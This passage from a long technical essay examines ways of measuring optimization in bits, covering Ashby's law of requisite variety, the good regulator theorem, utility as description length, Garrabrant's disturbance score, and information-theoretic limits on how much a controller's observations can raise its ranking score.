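Relative entropy is a partial exception. If the machine draws each digit as a zero with probability 3/4, a controller that always produces 00000 has a relative entropy of 2.1 bits from the uncontrolled distribution, and one that always produces 11111 has 10 bits. Exchanging the two strings changes the number because they have different probabilities without control. But the number depends only on those probabilities, not on which string somebody wants.

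Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, listed three criteria for judging a regulator, a device that counteracts disturbances: whether every outcome belongs to a set of good events, whether the outcomes have a small root mean square on some numerical scale, and whether their entropy is small. They wrote that the criteria tend to be similar for outcomes on an additive scale, though a mathematician could devise examples in which they are "essentially independent". They chose entropy, which also works when one can only sort the outcomes into classes, as with the species of fish in a net.

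Conant and Ashby illustrate regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where the good events are the hits. A hunter who always misses by exactly a metre to the left never produces a good event, but regulates perfectly by the criterion they adopted, because the outcome has zero entropy. As the blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out, any state satisfies the criterion as long as you always end up in the same one. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state with the same action, where "best" means best by this criterion.

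### Ashby's acceptable set

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, had earlier treated the two matters separately. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby called the number of different values a variable can take the variable's "variety", and usually measured it as a logarithm.

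Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. To get the same outcome in every row, a regulator must move to a new column each time. Once it has used every column, it must reuse one, and a new outcome appears. With r rows and c columns, there are at least r/c different outcomes. In logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's moves. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety" and called it the law of requisite variety.

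He also proved a version for entropies. Write X for the disturbance, A for the regulator's move and Y for the outcome, and suppose that the table itself can absorb up to K bits, so that H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − K. His steps then give

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ K + I(X;A)

Ashby's inequality has the same form as the Touchette–Lloyd inequality, which came 44 years later. Ashby assumed a value for K, whereas Touchette and Lloyd defined the blind maximum and calculated it from the dynamics. Ashby's disturbance also need not be an earlier state of the system whose outcome he measured.

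Ashby derived the law while "ignoring for the moment any idea of a target", and introduced a target only when he applied the law to living things. He wrote that only a few of the values an organism's essential variables could take are compatible with its life. A regulator succeeds if it keeps every outcome within this acceptable set. The set works as a preference ordering with two levels, since Ashby didn't rank the outcomes inside it or those outside it.

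One of his tables, with five rows and four columns, shows why the law can't replace the set. If the target is outcome *a*, the regulator can always win. If the target is *b*, it loses whenever the disturbance is the third row, and if the target is *c*, it always loses. The disturbances and available moves are the same in all three cases, so counting them can't show which target the regulator can always achieve.

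Ashby's example of a press photographer has the same gap. He argued that a photographer with twenty subjects, each needing a different exposure and focus, must have a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives. But leaving the lens cap on gives twenty uniform negatives with one setting. The cap absorbs all the variety, which the simple form of the law assumes cannot happen. These negatives are useless because the photographer needs them to be good as well as uniform.

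In a later passage, Ashby had a separate controller set the target that the regulator must aim for. If the regulator can cancel every disturbance, the controller has complete control and can even set a sequence of different targets.

The string machine shows how such a sequence affects the two counts. Before each run, somebody picks one of the eight possible patterns for the first three digits at random. The controller reads the first three digits of the draw and flips those that differ from the pattern. Every run hits its target and scores 3 bits for it. But because the targets are random, all 32 strings remain equally likely, so ΔH is zero. To an observer who doesn't know the targets, the controller's eight possible actions are also equally likely whatever the draw, so I(X;A) is zero.

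An observer who knows the targets can record where each outcome differs from its target. The first three digits of this record are always 0, so its entropy is only 2 bits. Ashby made a similar point about a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The searchlight's angle to the ground varies widely, but its angle to the aircraft stays at zero.

### Choosing the variables

The searchlight example suggests a reply to the relabelling argument, that values do enter an entropy calculation when someone chooses which variables to include. Forcing the world-saving switch to 1 gives a ΔH of 1 bit if the system is the switch alone, but zero at best if the system also includes the photon of waste heat. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky separated the variables by whether people care about them, and wrote that life is pretty much all about moving entropy into variables that don't matter to us.

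The reply is right that the boundary can express a value judgement, and that ΔH depends on it. But forcing the switch to 0 removes one bit from the switch even though it destroys the world. Leaving out the photon treats states that differ only in the photon as equally good, without determining whether 1 is better than 0. The more classes of equally good states there are, the more ways there are to rank them. If we describe the five-digit strings only by their number of zeros, there are six classes and 720 ways to rank them from worst to best.

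Choosing a different variable doesn't help if we calculate it from the outcome. When a controller always produces the worst outcome, every such variable is constant and has zero entropy. We could get around this by adding noise. For example, a display could show 0 after a good outcome and a random number from 1 to 31 after a bad one. Its entropy would be zero only if every outcome were good. But whoever builds the display has to know which outcomes are good, so its design already includes the preference ordering.

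Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that if our preferences didn't separate the variables we care about from everything else, the second law of thermodynamics would prevent us from ever optimizing anything. He compared having such "maxentropy preferences" to trying to think in a universe without order.

This claim is too strong for a small system. Suppose no photon is present and the switch may start at 0 or 1. The physics is reversible, so these two starting states must lead to at least two possible final states. Somebody who ranks all four combinations of switch and photon without ties could still make both starting states end in the best two. The second law only prevents them from guaranteeing the single best one. The claim is more plausible for a large system, where somebody with strong and unrelated preferences about every stray photon would need to control them all.

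### Reading the ordering off behaviour

If nobody supplies an ordering, we might try to infer one from what the system typically does, but using that ordering to measure the system's optimization "gets a bit circular". A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a ball that rolls down a hill and gets stuck in one of three holes. It lands in the large hole twice as often as in the medium one and ten times as often as in the small one. The participant suggested that these frequencies might serve as something like the ball's utility function.

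The circularity inflates the score. The three holes have frequencies of 10/16, 5/16 and 1/16. If we rank them by frequency and take a uniform default, they score 1.58, 0.58 and 0 bits. The ball averages 1.17 bits, against 0.72 for a random choice of hole. Ranking outcomes by frequency gives the highest mean score of any strict ordering, so any uneven process would beat the random choice, and a die loaded to land on 2 would count as optimizing for twos.

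Ranking positions by height avoids the circularity because we can fix that ordering before we watch the ball, though the observer still has to choose height. *Order-theoretic optimization* counts a ball rolling down a hill as optimizing, but notes that such a system may contain no one who judges states as better or worse.

Yudkowsky's stricter test requires that positing a mind shorten the description of what we observe. We use some of the evidence to support the claim that an optimizer exists, some to infer its target and some to infer its power. The hypothesis must then explain, or preferably predict, the remaining evidence better, and this improvement must exceed the amount of evidence already used. Yudkowsky called the surplus an "epistemic profit".

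Suppose the string machine produces 00000 on every run. Without a theory, reporting each result takes 5 bits. Naming 00000 as the target also takes 5 bits, and we might add another 10 for the claim that there is a reliable controller. After that, reporting the results takes no more bits. The two totals are equal after three runs, and after 20 the theory has saved 100 − 15 = 85 bits.

A full ranking of all 32 strings would take about 118 bits to state. At 5 bits a run, recovering those bits would take 24 runs. Even then, most of the ranking would go unused, because the data show only which string ranks first. An observer who never sees the controller fail has no reason to infer more than a division between the target and all other strings.

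The budget stops us from reading a preference into a single random string. But the savings come from how predictable the outcomes are, and renaming the outcomes doesn't change that. If the designer wanted 11111 but wired the controller backwards, so that it tended to produce 00000, an observer would infer a preference for 00000 and get the same net savings. The inferred ordering describes what the controller tends to do, which in this case is the reverse of the designer's ordering.

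### Utility as description length

Another approach starts with a utility function and turns it into a probability distribution. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth did this in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). In his example, a code has short descriptions for states of the world with a house and long ones for states with piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

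An efficient code gives an outcome of probability P a description of −log P bits. Wentworth therefore chose a distribution, which he called a model, that gives high probability to outcomes with high utility u:

M(y) = 2^(α·u(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^(α·u(y′)) over all outcomes y′

Here α is any positive number, and Z makes the probabilities add to 1. The description of an outcome takes log Z − α·u(y) bits, so each additional unit of utility shortens it by α bits. Minimising the expected length is therefore the same as maximising expected utility. The expected length also splits into two parts:

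expected length = H(Y) + D(P||M)

where P is the distribution of the outcome Y. Making the outcome more predictable reduces the entropy, and making the distribution resemble the model reduces the relative entropy.

For three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, and α = 1, the model gives them probabilities 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. The results are:

| Result | Expected utility | Expected length | H(Y) | D(P\|\|M) |
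|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for certain | 4 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Middle for certain | 3 | 1.64 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Even gamble on worst and best | 2 | 2.64 | 1 | 1.64 |
| Worst for certain | 0 | 4.64 | 0 | 4.64 |

Certainty of the best outcome and certainty of the worst have the same entropy, as the relabelling argument implies. Their description lengths differ by 4 bits entirely because of relative entropy, which depends on the utility function through the model. The gamble has the same relative entropy to the model as the certain middle outcome, so its description is a bit longer only because it is less predictable.

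The variables we include determine how the length divides between the two parts. In Wentworth's example, we choose whether a coin or a die determines an outcome. Choosing the coin gives less entropy. But we could flip the coin and roll the die in either case, include both results in the description, and choose only which of them the outcome copies. The total entropy is then fixed at log 12, or 3.58 bits, so the choice can affect only the relative entropy.

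The number of these bits depends on the scale chosen for the utilities. Doubling every utility describes the same preferences, because it changes no choice between gambles, but the certain middle outcome would then beat the even gamble by 2 bits instead of 1. Wentworth pointed out that the scale is arbitrary. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found that the extra bits of one action over another are its extra expected utility, and concluded that the translation isn't a useful way to measure optimization in bits. Ranking bits don't depend on the scale, because multiplying every utility by a positive number doesn't change the ordering.

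### Six conditions that leave only expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later asked whether any measure could use the sizes of utility differences without depending on the units. They considered scores that take a default distribution Q, the distribution P that an action produces, and a utility function. They wanted such a score to meet six formal conditions:

- It varies continuously with Q, P and the utilities.
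- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't change it.
- Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change it.
- It is zero if P and Q have the same expected utility.
- It is higher for actions with higher expected utility.
- The score of a random mixture of two actions is the average of their scores, weighted by how often each occurs.

They proved that every score that meets all six conditions is expected utility, up to the choice of zero point and unit. The condition on mixtures makes the score an average of scores for single outcomes. These averages must rank all gambles as expected utility does, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, the outcome scores are the original utilities multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Requiring a score of zero when expected utility is unchanged fixes the constant, so only the unit can still be chosen.

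With utilities 0, 3 and 4 and a uniform default, the default expected utility is 7/3. If the unit is the difference between the best and worst outcomes, the certain middle outcome scores (3 − 7/3)/4 = 0.17 and the even gamble scores −0.08. If the unit is the default's standard deviation, the scores are 0.39 and −0.20. With either unit, the middle outcome's score is −2 times the gamble's. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allowed that some subtler unit might lead to something interesting, but they took the result as moderately strong evidence against that.

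Taken literally, the six conditions contradict one another. If we shrink all the utilities towards zero, the scaling condition keeps the score constant. But when the utilities reach zero, all outcomes have equal utility, so the score must be zero. By continuity, it must have been zero all along, which violates the condition that better actions score higher. To avoid this, we have to exclude the utility function of someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. This exclusion is harmless because such a person has nothing to optimize.

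Ranking bits meet the two conditions on units and the condition on mixtures. They aren't continuous, because the best outcome's score drops suddenly when another outcome becomes equally preferred. They also give a random draw a positive score, and they can give a higher score to a gamble with lower expected utility.

Whether these are faults depends on what you want to measure. A commenter compared taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, the conditions require it to score higher, even though the robbery may well be harder to carry out. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimization should get credit, and a robbery that brings in little money isn't very useful.

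### The least disturbance that does as well

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the condition on mixtures. His idea starts with a measure of disturbance that ignores goals, namely how far an action moves the world from the default. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote it with relative entropy:

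G = min D(Q||P′), over all distributions P′ with at least the expected utility of P

With utilities 0, 3 and 4 and a uniform default, making the middle outcome certain is an infinite disturbance by this measure, because it rules out outcomes that the default allows. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 also give an expected utility of 3, with a disturbance of 0.14 bits. The action therefore scores 0.14 bits, and the rest of its disturbance counts as wasted motion.

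When an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative. Its size is the smallest disturbance to P that would return expected utility to the default level. For the even gamble this is about 0.02 bits, so the gamble scores −0.02. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel showed that the combined score meets all their conditions except the one on mixtures.

Unlike entropy, this score depends on the preference ordering. The four-digit policy in the matching game, which makes 00000 much more likely, scores 0.89 bits if 00000 is the best string and the rest tie. If 00000 is the worst and the rest tie, the policy scores −1.68 bits. Mean ranking bits barely reflect this harm.

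For goals with only two levels, we can compare Garrabrant's score directly with ranking bits. Suppose success has probability q by default and a higher probability s under the controller. The least disturbance leaves the relative probabilities within each level alone, so only q and s matter:

D(Q||P′) = q · log(q/s) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − s)]

As s approaches 1, the last term grows without limit, so a controller that never fails has an infinite score unless success was certain by default. Its score in ranking bits would be log(1/q).

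Reversing the arguments removes the difference:

D(P′||Q) = s · log(s/q) + (1 − s) · log[(1 − s)/(1 − q)]

When s = 1, this equals log(1/q), the relative entropy of the default restricted to successful outcomes with respect to the original default. The table shows both versions for a target with a default probability of 1/8, such as the set of strings that begin with 000.

| Chance of success | Garrabrant's score, D(Q\|\|P′) | Reversed, D(P′\|\|Q) | Mean ranking bits |
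|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1/2 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.38 | 2.25 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 5.27 | 2.89 | 2.97 |
| 99.9999% | 16.9 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 100% | infinite | 3 | 3 |

Garrabrant's version gives many more bits to a more reliable controller. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9999% adds almost 12 bits, though it makes success only about 1% more likely. This is because D(Q||P′) measures how strongly the default's results would count, on average, as evidence against P′. A single failure would refute the claim that a controller never fails, and the default fails seven times in eight. D(P′||Q) measures how strongly the controller's results count as evidence against the default. If the default hits the target with probability 1/8, one hit gives 3 bits of evidence.

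The six conditions don't determine the direction. If every outcome is possible by default, the reversed version is also zero when expected utility is unchanged and also rises with expected utility. Someone might reverse the measure so that it extends ranking bits, or keep the original direction because they care about eliminating the last few failures.

With more than two levels, neither direction gives ranking bits in general. For utilities 0, 3 and 4, the reversed version assigns 0.12 bits to getting the middle outcome with certainty, while the ranking score is 0.58 bits. Reaching an expected utility of 3 takes the fewest bits when the best outcome becomes more likely and the worst keeps some probability. The probabilities are then about 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48, which match Wentworth's model with α = 0.40.

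## How many ranking bits one bit of observation can buy

Under the Touchette–Lloyd bound, a controller with n bits of information about the initial state can reduce entropy by at most n bits more than the best blind controller can. Wentworth conjectured a similar limit for optimization, in which a controller that observes n additional bits can perform at most n additional bits of optimization.

The conjecture is false for the measure of optimization he chose, and a single observed bit can add any number of bits of optimization. Ranking bits obey a limit close to the conjectured one, but only if the default distribution comes from the blurred policy, which takes the same actions at the same rates but ignores the state.

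### Capacity for reaching goals

Wentworth borrowed his measure from communication theory, where a channel's capacity is the largest number of bits per use that a sender can get through to a receiver. Suppose the controller receives a random goal G before each run, independent of the initial state. It chooses its action from the goal and from whatever it observes of the state. An onlooker then sees the outcome, but not the state or the action, and tries to work out the goal. Wentworth counts the information that the outcome gives about the goal, under the best possible way of choosing actions:

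C = max I(G;Y)

In the string machine, a controller that reads nothing has C = 0, because all 32 outcomes stay equally likely whatever it sends. If it reads the first two digits, it can turn them into any of four patterns, so C = 2 bits. If it reads all five, C = 5 bits. Each observed digit adds exactly one bit, as Wentworth conjectured. His starting example was the single-digit version of this machine.

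The capacity C averages over goals, whereas ranking bits are defined for one preference ordering at a time. C depends on how many different outcomes the controller can bring about on demand. A controller with only the reset button can score 5 ranking bits, but its capacity is less than 1 bit because it can only press the button or leave it alone. With 32 buttons, one for each string, C is 5 bits.

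### A password and a parity bit

Wentworth soon found a counterexample, with help from commenters' attempts. A lock has a random 50-bit password. The controller sends a guess and a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message. Otherwise, it is a string of zeros.

A controller that knows the password can produce any message, so C is a million bits. A controller that doesn't know the password has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so C is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or a billionth of a bit. Observing the 50-bit password therefore increases C by almost a million bits.

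A second counterexample from the same discussion needs only one observed bit, and it was already known in communication theory. Jafar's *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information*, work presented at conferences in 2005, used the same kind of channel to show that one bit of knowledge at the sender's end can raise capacity without limit. The sender transmits a whole number between 0 and 2N − 1. On each use, the channel is randomly in an even or an odd state. It delivers numbers that match its state and replaces all others with a blank.

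With 32 possible numbers, a sender who doesn't know the state loses half of the numbers it sends, whichever ones it picks, so C = ½ · log 32 = 2.5 bits. A sender who knows the state can always match it. It can then choose freely among 16 numbers or produce a blank on purpose, so C = log 17 = 4.09 bits. Observing one bit therefore adds 1.59 bits of capacity. For numbers a million binary digits long, it raises the capacity from 500,000 bits to 999,999.

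Jafar also proved that Wentworth's exchange rate does hold for knowledge at the other end. If the onlooker learns the state S as well as the outcome, the total information about the goal is

I(G;Y,S) = I(G;Y) + I(G;S|Y)

The last term can't exceed the entropy of S, so giving the onlooker n bits adds at most n bits. Giving the controller the same n bits can add far more, because they change what happens as well as how someone interprets it.

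An observed bit can also be useless. In another of Jafar's examples, a switch decides at random whether the channel accepts the sender's symbol or a random one. Knowing the switch's present position doesn't help the sender, who can always choose a symbol as if the channel will accept it, because the choice makes no difference otherwise. In the parity channel, a complete record of past outcomes doesn't help either, because it reveals the channel's past states but not its present one.

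Between these extremes, some systems gain one bit for each bit they receive. *The Secrecy Capacity of The Gaussian Wiretap Channel with Rate-Limited Help* (2022) cites results on channels with normally distributed noise, in which a helper sends error-free bits to the sender or the receiver. This help raises the channel's capacity by exactly the rate at which the helper sends bits.

An observation can still give only a limited gain over a blind controller because, as one participant in the discussion pointed out, a controller without the observation can always guess it. Let K be the number of possible observations, C₁ the capacity with the observation and C₀ the capacity without it. The blind controller picks one of the K observations at random and does what the best sighted controller would do on seeing it. It guesses right with probability 1/K, and in those runs its outcomes carry as much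 information about the goal as the sighted controller's.

An onlooker who also learned which guesses were right would therefore get at least C₁/K bits per run. Learning this supplies at most h(1/K) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Without it, the onlooker still gets at least C₁/K − h(1/K) bits, so

C₁ ≤ K·C₀ + K·h(1/K)

For one observed bit, K = 2 and the limit is 2C₀ + 2. For n observed bits, the limit is at most 2ⁿ·C₀ + n + 1.44. The password example comes close to multiplying the capacity by 2⁵⁰, which shows that exponential growth can occur. Wentworth had suspected such growth. The inequality comes from a calculation using standard steps, not from a published theorem.

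### What the lock itself costs

A short password has a large effect only if a suitable lock exists. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) examined what such a lock uses up. The post models the world as a single string of bits that changes under fixed, reversible rules, so no information is ever lost. Even in this world, a small program can act as a lock by comparing two bits and, if they agree, swapping two others, which moves a chosen bit into the target position. But each use spoils two auxiliary bits that must start as 0 and 1, so the program needs a fresh pair each time.

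The controller must also know the rules, including which bits the lock compares and which it swaps. Describing these rules takes more bits than the lock delivers if every swap is listed separately. dr s doubted that this could be a general law, because regular rules have short descriptions. For example, the instruction to swap two whole blocks when the keys match hardly gets longer as the blocks grow. The post concludes that one bit can enable any amount of optimization, but only where the world is already arranged to allow it.

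A reader of the post drew the stronger conclusion that building a switch that leaves the world only two possible futures takes a lot of optimization, while flipping it later is only 1 bit of optimization because it just chooses between the two.

These replies help explain why most things don't behave like locks, but they don't make the conjecture true. Wentworth's capacity, like the Touchette–Lloyd bound, takes the dynamics as given. It includes neither the work of building the lock nor the knowledge of how it operates. With ranking bits, we can instead separate the password's contribution from everything else by changing the default distribution.

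### A limit for a single target

Suppose a preference ordering has two levels, and T is the set of successful outcomes. The actual policy reaches T with probability p, and its blurred version reaches it with probability q. How far p exceeds q determines how much information the controller's actions must contain.

I(X;A) is the relative entropy of P(x,a) from P(x)P(a), where P(x,a) is the distribution of states and actions under the actual policy and P(x)P(a) is their distribution under the blurred policy. The outcome y depends on x and a through the same dynamics under both policies, so the relative entropy over whole episodes (x, a, y) is also I(X;A).

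We can also divide that relative entropy into two other parts. One compares the outcomes alone, and the other compares the states and actions given the outcome. The second part is never negative. If P_Y and Q_Y are the distributions of the outcome under the actual and blurred policies, it follows that

D(P_Y||Q_Y) ≤ I(X;A)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. Sorting outcomes into successes and failures is another step of processing, so

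p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ I(X;A)

Expanding the left side and dropping (1 − p)·log[1/(1 − q)], which is never negative, gives the bound that applied earlier to relative entropy:

I(X;A) ≥ p·log(1/q) − h(p)

For example, suppose the blurred policy hits a target with probability 2⁻²⁰, so a success scores 20 bits, and the controller hits it 90% of the time. Then I(X;A) is at least 0.9 × 20 − 0.47, or about 17.5 bits.

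A controller that always succeeds has h(p) = 0, so its score can't exceed its information. This is Wentworth's conjecture for a fixed goal. A controller that sometimes fails has a mean score of p·log(1/q). This can exceed its information by at most h(p), which is never more than 1 bit.

Unlike the Touchette–Lloyd bound, this limit compares two policies that start from the same initial distribution. With 1 bit of information, the controller that copied 10101 or 11111 beat every blind policy from that start by 3.48 bits of entropy reduction. Its blurred version matches the state half the time, so producing 00000 scores exactly 1 bit when that version is the default.

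A controller reaches the limit only if its information has the right form. In a string machine with 20 digits, suppose the only success is to clear them all, and consider two controllers that each have 10 bits of information:

- A sensor reports the whole string correctly about 55% of the time, and otherwise reports some other string at random. The controller sends back what the sensor reports. It succeeds in 55% of runs and averages 11 bits.
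- A perfect sensor reports ten of the digits, and the controller guesses the rest. It succeeds once in 1,024 runs and averages 0.02 bits.

If the target required only those ten digits to be zero, the second controller would succeed every time and score 10 bits, while the first would average about 5.5.

Machine learning has a published version of the limit for a single target. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, studied algorithms whose output contains little information about the data they learned from. They proved that if two distributions P and Q give an event the probabilities p and q, then

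p ≤ [ D(P||Q) + 1 ] / log(1/q)

This is the same inequality with h(p) replaced by its upper bound of 1. When the two distributions are P(x,a) and P(x)P(a), the relative entropy is the mutual information.

Bassily and colleagues bound the probability that a learning algorithm overfits, meaning that its error rate on the sample differs widely from its true error rate. For any rule chosen without looking at the sample, a large difference is very unlikely. Overfitting is therefore a small target, which an algorithm is likely to hit only by using information about the sample. If the output has d bits of information about m examples, the two error rates differ by more than ε with probability below (d + 1)/(2mε² − 1). With 9 bits and 10,000 examples, the probability of a difference of more than 10 percentage points is at most about 5%.

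*Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) also bounds an event's probability when two variables are dependent, given its probability when they are independent. It replaces h(p) with the upper bound 2√(p(1 − p)), which allows an explicit solution for p.

### A limit on the mean score

An ordering with many levels allows a larger gap between score and information. The limit is easier to find with natural logarithms, which measure in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Let R be the ranking score in nats, measured against the blurred policy's outcomes, and let m be the mean of R under the actual policy.

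The derivation uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which *ML-PWS* (2025), a paper on estimating mutual information from recorded signals, states for any bounded function g:

D(P||Q) ≥ E_P[g] − ln E_Q[e^g]

E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q. With finitely many outcomes, the ranking scores are bounded, because any outcome that can occur under the actual policy can also occur under the blurred one. We can therefore set g = λR with 0 ≤ λ < 1, which makes the first average λm.

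For the second average, we need to know how the blurred policy scores against its own outcomes. As with any random draw from the default, it scores r nats or more with probability at most e⁻ʳ. Hence

E_Q[e^(λR)] = 1 + ∫ λ·e^(λr)·Q(R ≥ r) dr ≤ 1 + λ ∫ e^(−(1−λ)r) dr = 1/(1 − λ)

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Since D(P_Y||Q_Y) is at most I(X;A), this gives

I(X;A) ≥ λm + ln(1 − λ)

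For m of at least 1, the right side is largest when λ = 1 − 1/m, and the limit becomes

I(X;A) ≥ m − 1 − ln m

with the information also in nats. Ten bits are 6.93 nats, and m − 1 − ln m reaches 6.93 when m is 10.26 nats, or 14.8 bits. A controller with 10 bits of information can therefore average at most about 14.8 ranking bits.

| Information (bits) | Largest mean score (bits) | Excess (bits) |
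|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 9.10 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 14.80 | 4.80 |
| 20 | 25.59 | 5.59 |
| 100 | 107.66 | 7.66 |

With no information, the limit is 1.44 ranking bits, the average for a random draw. As information increases, the gap between the limit and the number of bits of information grows only logarithmically, so the ratio of the two approaches one.

The string machine can come as close to this limit as we like if its strings are long and strictly ranked. When a controller sends back its sensor's reading, the outcome has a 1 wherever the sensor was wrong. A sensor whose errors tend to form high-ranking strings, in the right proportions, therefore produces the best possible distribution of scores. With 10 bits of information, half of the runs score less than 10.3 bits, but occasional very high scores raise the mean to 14.8.

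A more ordinary controller falls well short of the limit. Suppose an analyst tests 1,024 false hypotheses and reports only the smallest p-value. The initial state is the list of p-values, the action is the choice of which one to report, and smaller p-values rank higher. The blurred policy reports one at random, so the ranking score is minus the logarithm of the reported p-value. The choice contains 10 bits of information about the list, and the reported result scores 10.83 bits on average.

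*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives a general bound on the bias from this kind of selection. If each estimate varies around its true value no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, choosing which one to report biases the result by at most σ·√(2I), where I is the information in nats that the choice contains about the estimates. For the best of 1,024 estimates, the bound is 3.7σ. Russo and Zou extended the result to quantities with heavier tails, such as ranking scores. In an appendix, they found that a selected p-value is unlikely to be far below e⁻ᴵ, so a selected ranking score is unlikely to be far above the information.

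That statement is closely related to the limit on the mean score, but the formula m − 1 − ln m for ranking bits is calculated from standard inequalities and is not a theorem that they or others state in this form. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) uses the same general method, taking the logarithm of an average like E_Q[e^(λR)] to bound how far dependence can move a variable's mean. Applied to an exponentially distributed score with a mean of 1 nat, the method gives the formula for ranking bits.

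### The baseline and the credit for information

These limits are consistent with the password example, in which a short observation has an enormous effect. A smaller lock shows why. Its password has 5 bits and its message has 20. Only one message counts as a success, and a wrong password produces a string of zeros, which isn't that message. The controller reads the password and sends it with the successful message, so it always succeeds.

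A uniform count over the 2²⁰ possible messages gives this outcome 20 ranking bits, but the controller has only 5 bits of information about the password. Its blurred version always sends the wanted message but guesses the password at random, so it succeeds once in 32 runs. Against that default, success scores 5 bits, which equals the information. The other 15 bits come from always sending the wanted message, which a blind controller can also do because that choice doesn't depend on the password.

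The two parts don't add up in the same way when success is uncertain. Against the uniform count, the blurred policy averages only 20/32 = 0.63 bits, because its good choice of message usually comes to nothing. Learning the password raises the average to 20 bits. In that sense, observing 5 bits buys 19.4 ranking bits, much as in Wentworth's example. For a target with uniform probability u, the mean score splits as

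p·log(1/u) = p·log(1/q) + p·log(q/u)

The information limits the first term on the right. The second term is the value of the blind choice multiplied by p, the probability of success. Information can greatly increase this term by raising p, even though a blind controller could have made the same choice.

A third possible baseline is the blind policy most likely to hit the target from the same initial distribution. For controllers that always succeed, the baselines compare as follows:

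| Controller | Information | Score, uniform count | Score, blurred policy | Score, best blind policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the lock with a 5-bit password | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Resets a five-digit string to 00000 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads five digits and flips the 1s, with no reset available | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Does the same with an unused reset button available | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the last row, the blurred policy and the best blind policy give different results as baselines. The controller's actions depend on what it reads, so its blurred version fails and the whole score is attributed to information. But the controller didn't need that information, since a blind controller could have pressed the reset button. The blurred policy is the right baseline for measuring how much information a controller used, while the best blind policy is the right one for how much it gained by observing.

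With the ordinary ranking score, every controller is measured against the same default, and both baselines lose this advantage. The blurred policy varies between controllers, so a high score against it can reflect a poor blurred policy. Calculating the blurred policy also requires knowing how often the controller takes each action.

Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, keeps the uniform baseline and accounts for predictable targets separately. He considers an algorithm that searches a space Ω for a hidden target set of k elements, with help from a source of information F, such as training data. If T is now the random target set, the average probability that a query succeeds satisfies

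p ≤ [ I(T;F) + D(P_T||U_T) + 1 ] / log(|Ω|/k)

The denominator is the ranking score of a success against a uniform count. The relative entropy between the distribution of targets and the uniform distribution measures how predictable the target is before anyone consults F. In one of his examples, an algorithm chooses among 2¹⁰⁰ rules for classifying 100 cases and must misclassify fewer than 10. A random rule does this with probability 2⁻⁵⁹. If all targets are equally likely beforehand and the training data contain 30 bits about the target, the algorithm succeeds with probability at most 31/59, or about 53%. *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (2020) extends the result to other ways of measuring a search's success.

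The formula applies to the small lock if we treat the password and message as a pair to search for. There are 2²⁵ pairs, so success requires 25 bits. The message is always the same, which makes 20 of those bits predictable, and reading the password supplies the other 5. Without the password, though, the formula allows a success rate of up to 21/25, or 84%, when the true maximum is 1 in 32. The bound is loose because the formula depends only on the number of predictable bits, and a target that had the same value most of the time could be equally predictable and much easier to hit. Comparing the controller with its blurred policy avoids this looseness, because the blurred policy already sends the right message. When I(X;A) is zero, the inequality with both probabilities forces p to equal q, which is at most 1/32.

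Montañez also uses a measure called active information, the logarithm of how many times more likely success is than under uniform sampling. Mutual information doesn't limit this measure in the same way. In the 20-digit string machine, raising the chance of clearing every digit from 2⁻²⁰ to 1% gives 13.4 bits of active information, but 0.12 bits of mutual information are enough to achieve it. The mean ranking score is only 0.2 bits, because 99 runs in 100 still fail. A small amount of mutual information can therefore greatly increase a tiny probability of success, but reliable success requires much more.

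For robots, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, use the best blind policy as the baseline. They wanted a ceiling on performance that holds for any software, given only the task and the robot's sensor. If b is the success rate of the best blind policy and O is the sensor's reading, their result for a single decision with two possible results, success or failure, is that p can't exceed the largest value for which

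p·log(p/b) + (1 − p)·log[(1 − p)/(1 − b)] ≤ I(X;O)

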